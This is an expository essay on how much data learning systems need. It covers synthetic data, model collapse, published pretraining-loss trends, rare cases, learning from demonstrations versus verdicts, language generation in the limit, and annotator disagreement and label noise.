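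The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. Later collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to pick out the pages that improve a model most. This selection reduces the share of training done on pages from which the model learns nothing, although it doesn't create information.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that counts as a very large run today. They expect data selection to matter less at the larger scale. A large model has more spare capacity for useless text than a small one. A developer who filters strictly at that scale also has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

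However, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, though further passes added less and less. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* what a developer could achieve with a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited computing. They combined repetition with larger models, a much stronger penalty on large weights and averaging over several models, and estimated that this combination needs 5.17 times less data than their standard method. Repetition supplies no new information, but it lets a learner use more computing to extract more from the same text.

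*Synthetic data* are training examples generated by a program, usually another language model. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, started from 265 articles and books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Training a model directly on them didn't improve its answers to questions about their contents. They then had a larger, stronger model write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in each text relate to each other. Training the smaller model on this new text raised its accuracy on the questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. The new text added hardly any facts about the books, but it presented the original facts in many ways and included some of the stronger model's background knowledge.

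Synthetic data can supply new information when something other than the model checks it. For AlphaGeometry, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a program generate random geometric figures and work out what followed from them, which produced 100 million theorems with proofs and used no human examples. With a search procedure, the trained system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. The rules of geometry determined every conclusion in principle, but finding those conclusions took computation.

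Training on synthetic data can make a model worse if there is no check or fresh human text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Unusual content disappeared first, because a finite sample of output often omits it and the next generation is then trained without it. Other researchers later found in experiments that keeping the original text in the training data largely prevents this. Patel and Han point out that labs use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test how far it can stretch a limited supply of text.

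### The 2026 pretraining-loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first long series of losses that outsiders had seen from a leading lab, so that labs could use a shared measure for safety limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI mostly exploits one simple process, training a compressor on a very large collection of data. A model that predicts well is also a good compressor, because a program can use its predictions to encode likely tokens in fewer bits.

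The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't been trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

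机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. In terms of the program-length bound, GPT-4o needs about 1.30 bits to encode an average token of this code, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 1.10. GPT-6.2 Astra's prior knowledge makes the encoding 16% shorter.

The published figures don't establish that OpenAI has learned to get more out of its data. If E, the loss no amount of data could remove, is 0.6 for this code, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra cuts the reducible loss from 0.304 to 0.161. With a β of 0.37, 5.6 times as much data of the same kind would produce that cut, and so would the same amount of data used 5.6 times as efficiently. A larger model could also account for part of it. If E is 0.4, the factor is only 2.5. OpenAI has published neither E nor the number of tokens. Raschka would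 like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, but not the effect of better data from that of better models.

The bend in the curve in 2026 could plausibly come from OpenAI catching up after a slow period, which would produce the same bend as a sudden change in how models use data. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. On this account, it solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing capacity it had been unable to exploit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, provides evidence consistent with this, noting that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also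 reports doubts about the measurement, including the small size of the test set and a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, though that change came with GPT-4o and so can't explain the bend in 2026.

Anthropic's own curve, published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides a partial check. 机器之心 gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three models from June 2024 to February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. Anthropic uses different test data, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in 2026 in Anthropic's curve, but a less clear one. This is probably partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

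Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for much of the recent gain in capability, which would explain how Anthropic stayed at the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations per model. This is better evidence of efficiency than the curve alone, but it concerns computation, and a method that reaches the same loss with less computation doesn't necessarily need fewer tokens.

Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. Conversely, Techkoll notes that OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026 that doesn't appear in two capability indices. A model with a lower loss starts a new task with more relevant knowledge, on average,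 but we can't tell from the loss how many examples a particular task will take.

### Why rare cases still cost many examples

Averages hide rare cases. Suppose a certain situation comes up once in 100,000 inputs and has its own rule, as century years do in the calendar. A sample of 100,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and it takes about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If learning the special rule takes 1,000 examples, the learner needs about 100 million inputs.

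The PAC guarantee helps only if it is much stricter than usual. With ε = 0.01, a learned function can get all of these cases wrong and still be well within its permitted error. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy on them requires an ε of one in a million. For a target with a 1,000-bit program, that raises the bound from 70,000 examples to about 700 million.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) observed the effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. A model with 176 billion parameters answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are the hardest, because they can't be inferred from other facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models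 Hallucinate* that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model that always answers should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A large supply of rare items can also produce the low exponents in scaling laws. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studied a learner that only memorises. If the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), the learner's error falls as 1/D^(a/(1+a)). An exponent of 0.28 corresponds to an a of about 0.39, which makes the thousandth item about 25 times as common as the ten-thousandth. Each further improvement therefore depends on much rarer items. Real networks do more than memorise, so this explanation is possible but not established.

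A system needs far less data if its developers collect rare cases on purpose. A company that knows which situation it is missing can search for, stage or simulate 1,000 examples instead of sifting through 100 million ordinary inputs. A system can also look up a rare fact in a document when it needs it. Neither method helps with a situation that nobody has thought of.

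## What changes when a question has several correct answers?

Most of the bounds so far assume that each input has exactly one correct output, but many tasks allow several. A theorem can have many valid proofs, many programs can meet the same specification, and a chess position can have several winning moves. Whoever sets such a task usually wants one good answer and doesn't mind which.

The target is then a rule of correctness, which assigns to each question a set of correct answers. The learner returns a single answer and makes an error only if that answer lies outside the set. The set is still definite, even though the learner doesn't know it. (It is a different problem when people disagree about what belongs in the set.)

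If a question has only one right answer, a learner that sees the answer knows everything about that question. If it has several, a training example can reveal more or less:

- The full set of correct answers. For chess endings with up to seven pieces, computers have worked out the result of every position, so an example can list all the winning moves.
- A verdict on an answer that the learner proposes. A proof checker such as Lean gives a verdict when it accepts or rejects a proof.
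- A demonstration, which shows one correct answer and says nothing about the others. A proof in a textbook is a demonstration.

People produce demonstrations as part of their ordinary work, and fine-tuning a language model on written answers usually relies on them alone.

### A simple rule or a simple demonstrator

A learner that sees only demonstrations has to assume something about where they come from. It could assume that the demonstrator is one of a small number of candidates, each with known habits. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) propose assuming only that the rule that determines which answers are correct is one of a small number of candidates.

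Limiting the number of candidate rules for correctness is a weaker assumption than limiting the number of candidate demonstrators. If 100 questions have two correct answers each, a single rule describes which answers are correct, but there are 2^100 ways to pick one correct answer for every question, and each is a possible demonstrator. Conversely, each demonstrator corresponds to just one rule, which accepts the answers that the demonstrator sometimes gives. If the demonstrator is always right, a learner that satisfies this rule is always right too. A thousand candidate demonstrators therefore never require more than a thousand candidate rules.

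Copying the demonstrator can also be much harder than answering correctly. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, the learner needs no examples to answer correctly. But it cannot work out from any number of examples which answer a particular demonstrator would give to a new question.

### How maximum likelihood can fail

*Maximum-likelihood* training picks, from some class of models, the one that gives the training answers the highest probability. Fine-tuning on demonstrations normally works this way. It has a good guarantee if the demonstrator is always right and belongs to a small class of models, since the number of examples then grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. Joshi, Li and colleagues show that it can fail completely when only the rule is simple. One of their examples needs just one question, with 200 possible answers:

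1. Rule A accepts a certain answer y and 99 others. Rule B accepts y and 100 others, none of which rule A accepts. Rule B is the true one.
2. The learner has one model for each rule. Each model picks at random, with equal probability, among the answers its rule accepts.
3. The demonstrator always gives the answer y.
4. Model A gives y a probability of 1/100 and model B gives it 1/101, so every demonstration slightly favours model A. After 1,000 demonstrations, the data are about 21,000 times as likely under model A.
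5. Maximum likelihood therefore picks model A, which is right only when it happens to answer y, or 1% of the time.

More data makes the wrong choice more certain, even though both rules accept the answer in every training example. This happens because the method fits how often the demonstrator gives each answer, and neither model allows for a demonstrator who prefers one correct answer to another.

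A richer class would include a model that always answers y, but learning can fail in another way. Suppose the true rule accepts only the answer 0 to every question, and the other candidate rule accepts both 0 and 1. If models may have any preferences among acceptable answers, one of the best-fitting models answers 0 to every training question and 1 to all others. A model that always answers 0 fits equally well. Both have the same likelihood, so which one is learned depends on the learner's inductive bias.

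These examples show that maximum likelihood has no general guarantee in this setting, not that it usually fails. The LIMA model learned to give helpful answers from maximum likelihood training on 1,000 demonstrations, presumably because pretraining had already given it a suitable bias.

### Learning without copying

The learner that Joshi, Li and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every candidate rule, starting at 1. For each question, it scores each possible answer by adding up the weights of the rules that accept it, then gives the answer with the highest score. After it sees a demonstrated answer, it drops every rule that rejects that answer and doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

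The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the rules it drops for supporting only its own answer weigh at least as much as the rules whose weight it doubles. The learner never drops the true rule, which always accepts the demonstration, and it doubles that rule's weight each time it makes an error. After M errors the true rule has weight 2^M, which can't exceed the total at the start. With a million candidate rules, the learner therefore makes at most 19 errors, however many questions it faces, even though it never finds out which of its answers were wrong.

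The doubling is essential, because a learner that drops rules without changing the other weights can make nearly half a million errors with a million rules.

The learner can limit its average error on new questions by running through its training examples once, then answering each new question with the weights it had at a randomly chosen point in that run. With 1,900 examples and a million rules, its average error is guaranteed to be at most 19/1,900, or 1%. In the 200-answer example, the learner answers y from the start because both rules accept y.

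If the demonstrator sometimes gives bad answers, the learner has to change its weights by smaller amounts, and the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Computation is the bigger problem, because the learner stores a weight for every possible rule. If each rule is a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters, the number of examples grows in proportion to 32 million, but the learner has to store 2^(32 million) weights, one for each possible network. Joshi, Li and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation would do better than ordinary fine-tuning.

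### One verdict against any number of demonstrations

The logarithmic bound applies to a finite list of rules. For infinite classes of rules, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that demonstrations can be far less informative than verdicts. They developed most of their results with the help of Claude and ChatGPT.

In one example, every question has the possible answers 1, 2 and 3, and exactly two are correct. Most of the candidate rules accept 1 on every question, along with either 2 or 3, and the choice between 2 and 3 can vary arbitrarily from question to question. The one remaining rule accepts 2 and 3 on every question.

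The learner needs only one verdict to avoid all further errors. It proposes 1 as the answer to any one question. If the verdict is "correct", it answers 1 from then on, and if not, it answers 2.

Now suppose the learner sees only demonstrations, and the demonstrator never shows the answer 1. Under the further rule, the demonstrator can choose freely between 2 and 3, while under any of the other rules they have to show whichever of the two is correct. Either kind of rule can produce the same sequence of 2s and 3s, so the learner can't tell whether 1 is always right or always wrong.

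Suppose the further rule is true with probability 1/3. Otherwise, a coin toss for each question decides whether 2 or 3 is correct alongside 1. On a question the learner hasn't seen, the answer 1 is wrong with probability 1/3. The answer 2 is wrong with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and so is the answer 3. With 100,000 equally likely questions and 1,000 demonstrations, every learner has an average error of about 33%.

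This doesn't contradict the logarithmic bound. With 100,000 questions, the example contains 2^100,000 + 1 different rules, so that bound allows 100,000 errors.

The general result is about the answers that several rules share. A demonstrator can give only answers that two rules share. The data then fit both rules equally well, so the learner has to find answers that are right under both. In the example, the further rule and any other rule share only an arbitrary pattern of 2s and 3s, which is as hard to learn as an arbitrary yes-or-no function.

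Let ℓ be the largest number of correct answers that any question has. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules form a class that is learnable from full sets. Larger intersections make no difference, because any group of rules with no common answer to some question contains at most ℓ + 1 rules that also have no common answer to it. We can find these by picking one rule and, for each of its at most ℓ answers to that question, adding another from the group that rejects that answer.

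Verdicts don't have this weakness. If there are k possible answers, every class learnable from full sets is also learnable from verdicts, with at most about k times as many examples. The factor is k because a learner that guesses at random tests any particular answer about once in k tries. For chess, k is a few dozen, but for proofs it is the number of possible texts. A proof checker therefore helps only a learner that already guesses well, and the same is true of outcome feedback on long tasks.

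### The price of demonstrations

Even when demonstrations are enough to learn a class, they can require many more examples than full sets of correct answers. Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed can grow as fast as 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the permitted error and ℓ is the number of correct answers per question, while full sets need only about 1/ε. With three correct answers per question and a permitted error of 1%, that is a million demonstrations compared with a hundred full sets, ignoring constants and logarithms.

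Their construction shows where the exponent comes from. For ℓ = 3, the questions could be the 15,625 points of a 25 × 25 × 25 grid, with possible answers 1, 2 and 3. Which answers are correct depends on a hidden point t. Answer 1 is wrong if the question's first coordinate equals that of t, answer 2 if the second coordinates are equal, and answer 3 if the third are. The exception is that every question has a safe answer, either 1 or 2 by coin toss, which is correct regardless of t.

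Suppose the demonstrator always shows the safe answer. The demonstrations then contain no information about t. On a new question, answers 1 and 2 are each wrong with probability 2%, and answer 3 with probability 4%. To reduce its average error to 1%, the learner must know the safe answer to half of all questions, which takes about 11,000 random demonstrations.

If each example gives the full set of correct answers, the learner can answer 3 until it sees a set without a 3. One example in 25 has such a set, which reveals the third coordinate of t. From then on, the learner answers 1 at points with that coordinate and 3 everywhere else, and it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. On average, 36 examples are enough to bring the error rate below 1%. Being told whether 3 is correct for each example works just as well.

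If the grid doubles in each direction and the permitted error halves, the learner needs eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many full sets.

The exponent applies to the worst class with the least helpful demonstrator. Hanneke and colleagues note that other classes of the same dimension need only about 1/ε demonstrations. In the grid example, a demonstrator who varied their answers would reveal information about t.

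Demonstrations are harder to learn from in the agnostic setting, where no candidate rule has to be perfect. Suppose the same question is asked repeatedly and has three possible answers. Two-thirds of the time, two particular answers are both correct, and otherwise only the third is. The demonstrator picks at random among the correct answers, so all three appear equally often, whichever two form the pair. A learner told which two form the pair could choose one of them and be wrong a third of the time. Without that information, it is wrong 4/9 of the time, averaged over the three possible pairs, no matter how many demonstrations it sees.

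All these results require a fixed limit on the number of correct answers. Without one, no dimension of the usual kind, such as the VC dimension, determines which classes are learnable. When such a dimension is infinite for a class, it takes larger and larger values on finite parts of that class. Hanneke and colleagues show that no dimension with this property works here, using a sequence of classes on separate blocks of questions. In a block with s possible answers, each question has exactly one wrong answer, which can vary so freely that the class isn't learnable, even though random guessing is wrong only once in s tries on average.

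No dimension can decide learnability here. Such a dimension would be infinite for every one of these classes, so one could choose a finite part of the first class with dimension at least 1, of the second with dimension at least 2, and so on. The union of these parts would have infinite dimension, yet it is learnable, because random guessing is accurate enough in all the blocks where s is large and the few remaining blocks involve only finitely many rules. Proofs and programs have no natural limit on the number of correct answers, so they fall into this harder case.

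### Returning several answers

A learner may also be allowed to return k answers and count as successful if at least one is correct, a measure known in benchmarks as *pass@k*. Joshi, Li and colleagues show that when the demonstrator is always right, returning k answers lowers the maximum number of errors from the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules to the base-(k + 1) logarithm. With a million rules and nine answers per question, the maximum falls from 19 errors to 6.

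The gain is larger when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that letting the learner give two answers instead of one reduces the number of examples needed to match such a demonstrator from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε. In their example, a question has two possible answers, only one of them correct, and for ε = 0.01 the demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that gives one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be 95% sure which answer the demonstrator favours, whereas a learner that gives two can return both without seeing any demonstrations.

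This comparison favors the learner because it sets the best of the learner's several answers against the demonstrator's single answer. The gain is also useful only if there is a way to identify the good answer afterwards. A proof checker or software tests can do that, but other tasks rely on a grader who may be wrong.

### Naming the rule or producing a valid answer

A learner can sometimes produce correct answers forever without being able to identify the rule. The clearest results come from the theory of language learning, where a "language" is an infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a language from a known list of candidates and shows its strings to the learner one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner never sees a string marked as invalid.

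Mark Gold asked in 1967 whether a learner can *identify* a language in the limit, meaning that from some point on it always names the right candidate. He proved that this is impossible even for some simple families of languages, and Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which families allow it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) only requires the learner to *generate*, meaning that from some point on, every string it produces is new and belongs to the language.

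A simplified version of their example uses whole numbers instead of strings. The candidates are "all whole numbers from 0 upwards", "all from −1 upwards", "all from −2 upwards" and so on, plus "all whole numbers".

1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must at some point name "from 0 upwards", since that may be the truth.
2. As soon as it does, the adversary shows −1 and carries on upwards. The learner must at some point name "from −1 upwards".
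3. The adversary then shows −2, and so on without end.

In this way the adversary eventually shows every whole number, so the true language is "all whole numbers". But the learner has named a wrong candidate infinitely many times, so it hasn't identified the language. Generating is trivial here, because the largest number so far plus one is always new and valid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every list of candidates, even an infinite one. Candidates that come before the true language on the list and lack some of its strings will eventually fail to fit the data. After that, every earlier candidate that still fits contains the true language. The learner looks for candidates that fit the data and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. The true language is now one of these, and any that come after it lie inside it. The learner generates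 from the one furthest down the list that it has found, so it eventually produces only valid strings, though it cannot tell when it has reached that point. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) also covers families too large to list, and proves that wherever generation is possible, a learner can do it while ignoring the order and repetition of its examples.

With infinitely many candidates, the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. With finitely many, a fixed number of different examples is enough for generation, but not for identification. If the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", a learner can produce strings of even length from the start, since they belong to both languages. It can't identify the language after any fixed number of examples, because the adversary can delay showing strings of odd length for arbitrarily long.

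### The price in breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method may eventually produce only a narrow selection of the valid strings, because it keeps switching to smaller candidate languages. A system that writes valid proofs but always uses the same technique would have the same fault.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for most collections of languages, a learner can't both avoid invalid strings and cover every valid string it hasn't seen. This holds at least for a large class of models that includes next-token predictors. If one can check which strings such a model can produce, a model that covers exactly the valid ones can be used to identify the language, so the problem of identification returns. In the whole-number example, a model that still produces negative numbers is wrong if the language starts at 0, while one that has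 stopped producing them misses half of the language if the language contains all whole numbers.

Examples of invalid strings remove the difficulty because they provide information that no number of valid strings can. The learner can then choose the first candidate on the list that agrees with every valid and invalid example it has seen. Every wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually disagrees with some example, so the learner settles on the true language and can generate all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback on a model's answers after pretraining may help for this reason.

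A learner can achieve partial breadth even without invalid examples. Breadth here is the share of the first n strings of the language, ranked in some order, that the learner produces as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei had earlier proved that a single learner can guarantee a share of at least half for every list of candidates. No learner can guarantee more, even if it knows the language, because the adversary shows one string for every string the learner produces and can claim about half of them first. A learner that produces three strings per example can reach three-quarters.

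A learner that covers half of a language overall can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language, so that good coverage of one topic or style can't make up for neglect of another. The best coverage that a learner can guarantee by this measure ranges from one half down to zero, depending on the candidate languages. If the strings lie along a line, a single learner can achieve the best guarantee for every candidate at once, but this may be impossible if they vary in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use. Covering one candidate as evenly as possible may then mean covering another less well, so the learner's designer has to decide which languages matter most.

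## What changes when competent people disagree about the answer?

A task with many correct answers can still have a definite rule that separates them from the wrong ones, as proofs do. For tasks like judging letters of condolence, people may disagree about the rule itself. Suppose three experienced readers mark the same letter, and two call it tactful while the third calls it tactless. There are three possible reasons:

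- The third reader made a mistake, perhaps by skipping a line, and would change the mark on a second reading.
- The question left something out. The third reader pictured a letter to a stranger and the others a letter to a close friend, and all three would agree if the instructions named the recipient.
- The third reader has a different standard, for example that a letter to the bereaved should never mention the writer's own losses.

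*Annotators* are the people who label data. *Label noise* means wrong labels on items that have a right answer, and *human label variation* means differences between competent annotators' labels that are not mistakes.

Collecting more labels averages out mistakes, but it can't supply a missing instruction. If a million readers each picture one of two possible recipients at random, their labels show very precisely how the readers split, but not which recipient the asker meant. When people apply different standards, more labels give a better estimate of how many people hold each standard, but someone still has to decide which one the system should follow.

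### The cost of mistakes

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analyzed how labeling mistakes affect learning in the simplest case. Each correct label flips independently with probability η, where η is less than one half. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Finding that rule can take too long, as it does for noisy parities, even though the examples contain enough information to learn from.

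Suppose a bad rule errs on a fraction ε of inputs. Only the inputs on which it differs from the target can help the learner tell the two apart. On these, the label supports the target with probability 1 − η and the bad rule with probability η, so the target leads by 1 − 2η. Detecting a lead of that size takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2η)² such inputs, just as a slightly biased coin takes more tosses to expose than a heavily biased one. These inputs make up a fraction ε of the data, so the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/(ε(1 − 2η)²). (Angluin and Laird's own proof has ε² in place of ε, which Laird later improved.)

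The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 1.6 at 10% noise, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that no learner can avoid this factor in general, even one that receives its examples in quantum form.

A developer can also pay several people to label each item and take the majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, five votes reduce an error rate of 10% to below 1%, but reducing an error rate of 40% to the same level takes about 130 votes. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) calculates that voting needs about as many labels in total as learning directly from noisy labels. Voting is therefore most useful when new items are harder to get than new labels.

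Real mistakes are rarely this uniform, because experts find some items harder than others, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out. Uneven error rates do no lasting harm if they stay below one half on every item. Angluin and Laird show what can happen otherwise, using two items that both deserve a "yes":

- Item a makes up 10% of the data, and annotators mislabel it 60% of the time.
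- Item b makes up the other 90%, and annotators mislabel it 48% of the time.

The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that wrongly answers "no" on item a disagrees with only 47.2%, so more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong rule. Deliberate corruption is also worse than random flips. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that if an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, the noise rate itself limits how accurate any learner can be.

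Angluin and Laird's learner can estimate the error rate η from how often the best rule conflicts with the labels, so η doesn't have to be given in advance. But this assumes that the conflicts are mistakes. If 20% of labels conflict with the best rule, every annotator may err 20% of the time, or 20% of annotators may consistently apply the opposite standard. With one label per item from an unnamed annotator, both cases produce the same data.

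### The ceiling on accuracy

When 80% of experts would say "yes" on every item and the other 20% would disagree, no single prediction can match more than 80% of individual verdicts. A perfect learner can still be right on every item if the dissenting verdicts are mistakes, but if they reflect a different standard, no answer can meet everyone's standard.

Two of these experts, picked at random, agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a system that always answers "yes" agrees with a randomly picked expert 80% of the time. The rate of agreement between experts therefore isn't an upper limit on a system's accuracy, although agreeing more often doesn't make the system a better judge than the experts.

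In general, the ceiling is the share of people who would choose an item's most common label, averaged over all items. If people are unanimous on half the items and split 60–40 on the rest, the ceiling is again 80%, although two people now agree 76% of the time. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, gives a similar but looser limit based on *entropy*, which measures how evenly the labels are spread.

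The 80% ceiling applies to a system that predicts one person's verdict without knowing who that person is. A system that knows whose verdict it is predicting may exceed 80%. A system can also match the majority verdict of a very large panel every time.

To calculate the ceiling, we need to know how people in general would split on each item, but many datasets have only about three labels per item. Three labels can never show an even split, because the closest result is two against one. If opinion is evenly divided on every item, the most common of three labels has an average share of 75%, so the estimated ceiling is 75% when the true one is 50%. For an 80–20 split, the estimate is 84% instead of 80%. Labeling mistakes lower the estimate, because they add disagreement that careful annotators wouldn't have.

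In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) measured how much these problems matter for GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 online comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a representative classifier disagreed with 38.8% of individual labels. An estimate taken directly from the raw label counts puts the unavoidable error at 25.8%. One correction for small samples raises this estimate to 39.1%, slightly above the classifier's error, while removing estimated labelling mistakes from the raw counts lowers it to 19.7%.

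Inoshita's estimates of how much of one classifier's error is unavoidable range from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method, so the classifier could have plenty of room to improve or none. After allowing for further variation in the analysis, Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

### Telling mistakes from variation

Labels alone don't show why people disagree, so some researchers also ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown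 who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

One item pairs a text saying that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for the label. Two of the other three annotators found the reason convincing, but the study still counts the label as an error.

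The annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own reasons, but on 188 of the 500 items at least one annotator rejected a reason they had written. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. The items came from a collection selected for disagreement, so these figures don't apply to ordinary data.

The judgements about reasons were also a better guide to errors than a large number of votes. Among the 100 labels with the least support from the other annotators, 47 were errors, whereas ranking the labels by the votes of 100 crowd workers found only 35.

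Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data using a model adapted from psychological testing. They assume that a label depends on how people in general understand the item, how the individual annotator understands it, how difficult the item is, the annotator's general habits (such as strictness), and momentary lapses (such as those due to tiredness).

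Whether errors seemed to come from the items or the annotators depended on how Chew and colleagues defined a correct label. When they treated the consensus label as correct, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators, which suggests that difficult items cause most errors. When they instead used each annotator's own later verdict, the variance was close to zero between items and 1.41 between annotators.

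Chew and colleagues also analysed who accepted whose reasons, and concluded that individual standards describe this task better than a single shared truth. Their evidence is mixed. By their criterion, if people apply individual standards, the variance between label-givers and the variance between particular pairs of label-giver and judge should both be much larger than the variance between items. The variance was 0.02 between label-givers and 0.23 between pairs, compared with 0.94 between items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, which may only mean that some people are stricter than others. All these estimates come from just four annotators, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut.

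Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found a weak link between disagreement and words such as "not", "every" and "most", which affect what follows from a sentence. Across 3,113 inference items with 100 labels each, features of this kind explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in how much people disagreed. A stronger link would help developers spot troublesome items before paying anyone to label them. Given one item with high disagreement and one with low disagreement, a classifier using these features ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The items came from a collection selected for disagreement, which may hide a stronger effect.

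One of these items is underspecified even though its logic is simple. The text is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", and the statement is that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Of 100 people, 25 thought the statement followed, 26 thought it contradicted the text and 49 chose neither. In strict logic it doesn't follow, but in conversation "can be" often hints at exceptions. Clearer instructions, unlike another hundred labels, could settle which sense of "follows" to use.

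Medical experts also disagree. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 biopsies each and compared the results with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus in 75% of their 6,900 diagnoses, including 96% of those for invasive cancer but only 48% of those for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Since the same people did so well on invasive cancer, a vague boundary between categories is a more likely explanation for the low figure than general carelessness, though the comparison alone can't confirm it. Showing each pathologist the same slides again would help. Repeating a diagnosis that differs from the consensus suggests a different standard, while changing it suggests a mistake or a borderline case.

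### One label, a distribution or a model of each person

Most developers take a majority vote of annotators and treat the result as correct. This works well for random mistakes, and a system that must either delete a post or leave it up needs a single answer in the end. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) objects that when standards differ between groups, voting favours whichever group has the most annotators.

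Suppose 70% of annotators find a certain kind of joke harmless and the rest find it offensive. By majority vote, a random panel of five will call such a joke harmless 84% of the time, and a panel of 25 will 98% of the time. Using a larger panel is the usual way to correct mistakes, but here it almost completely removes the minority's view from the labels.

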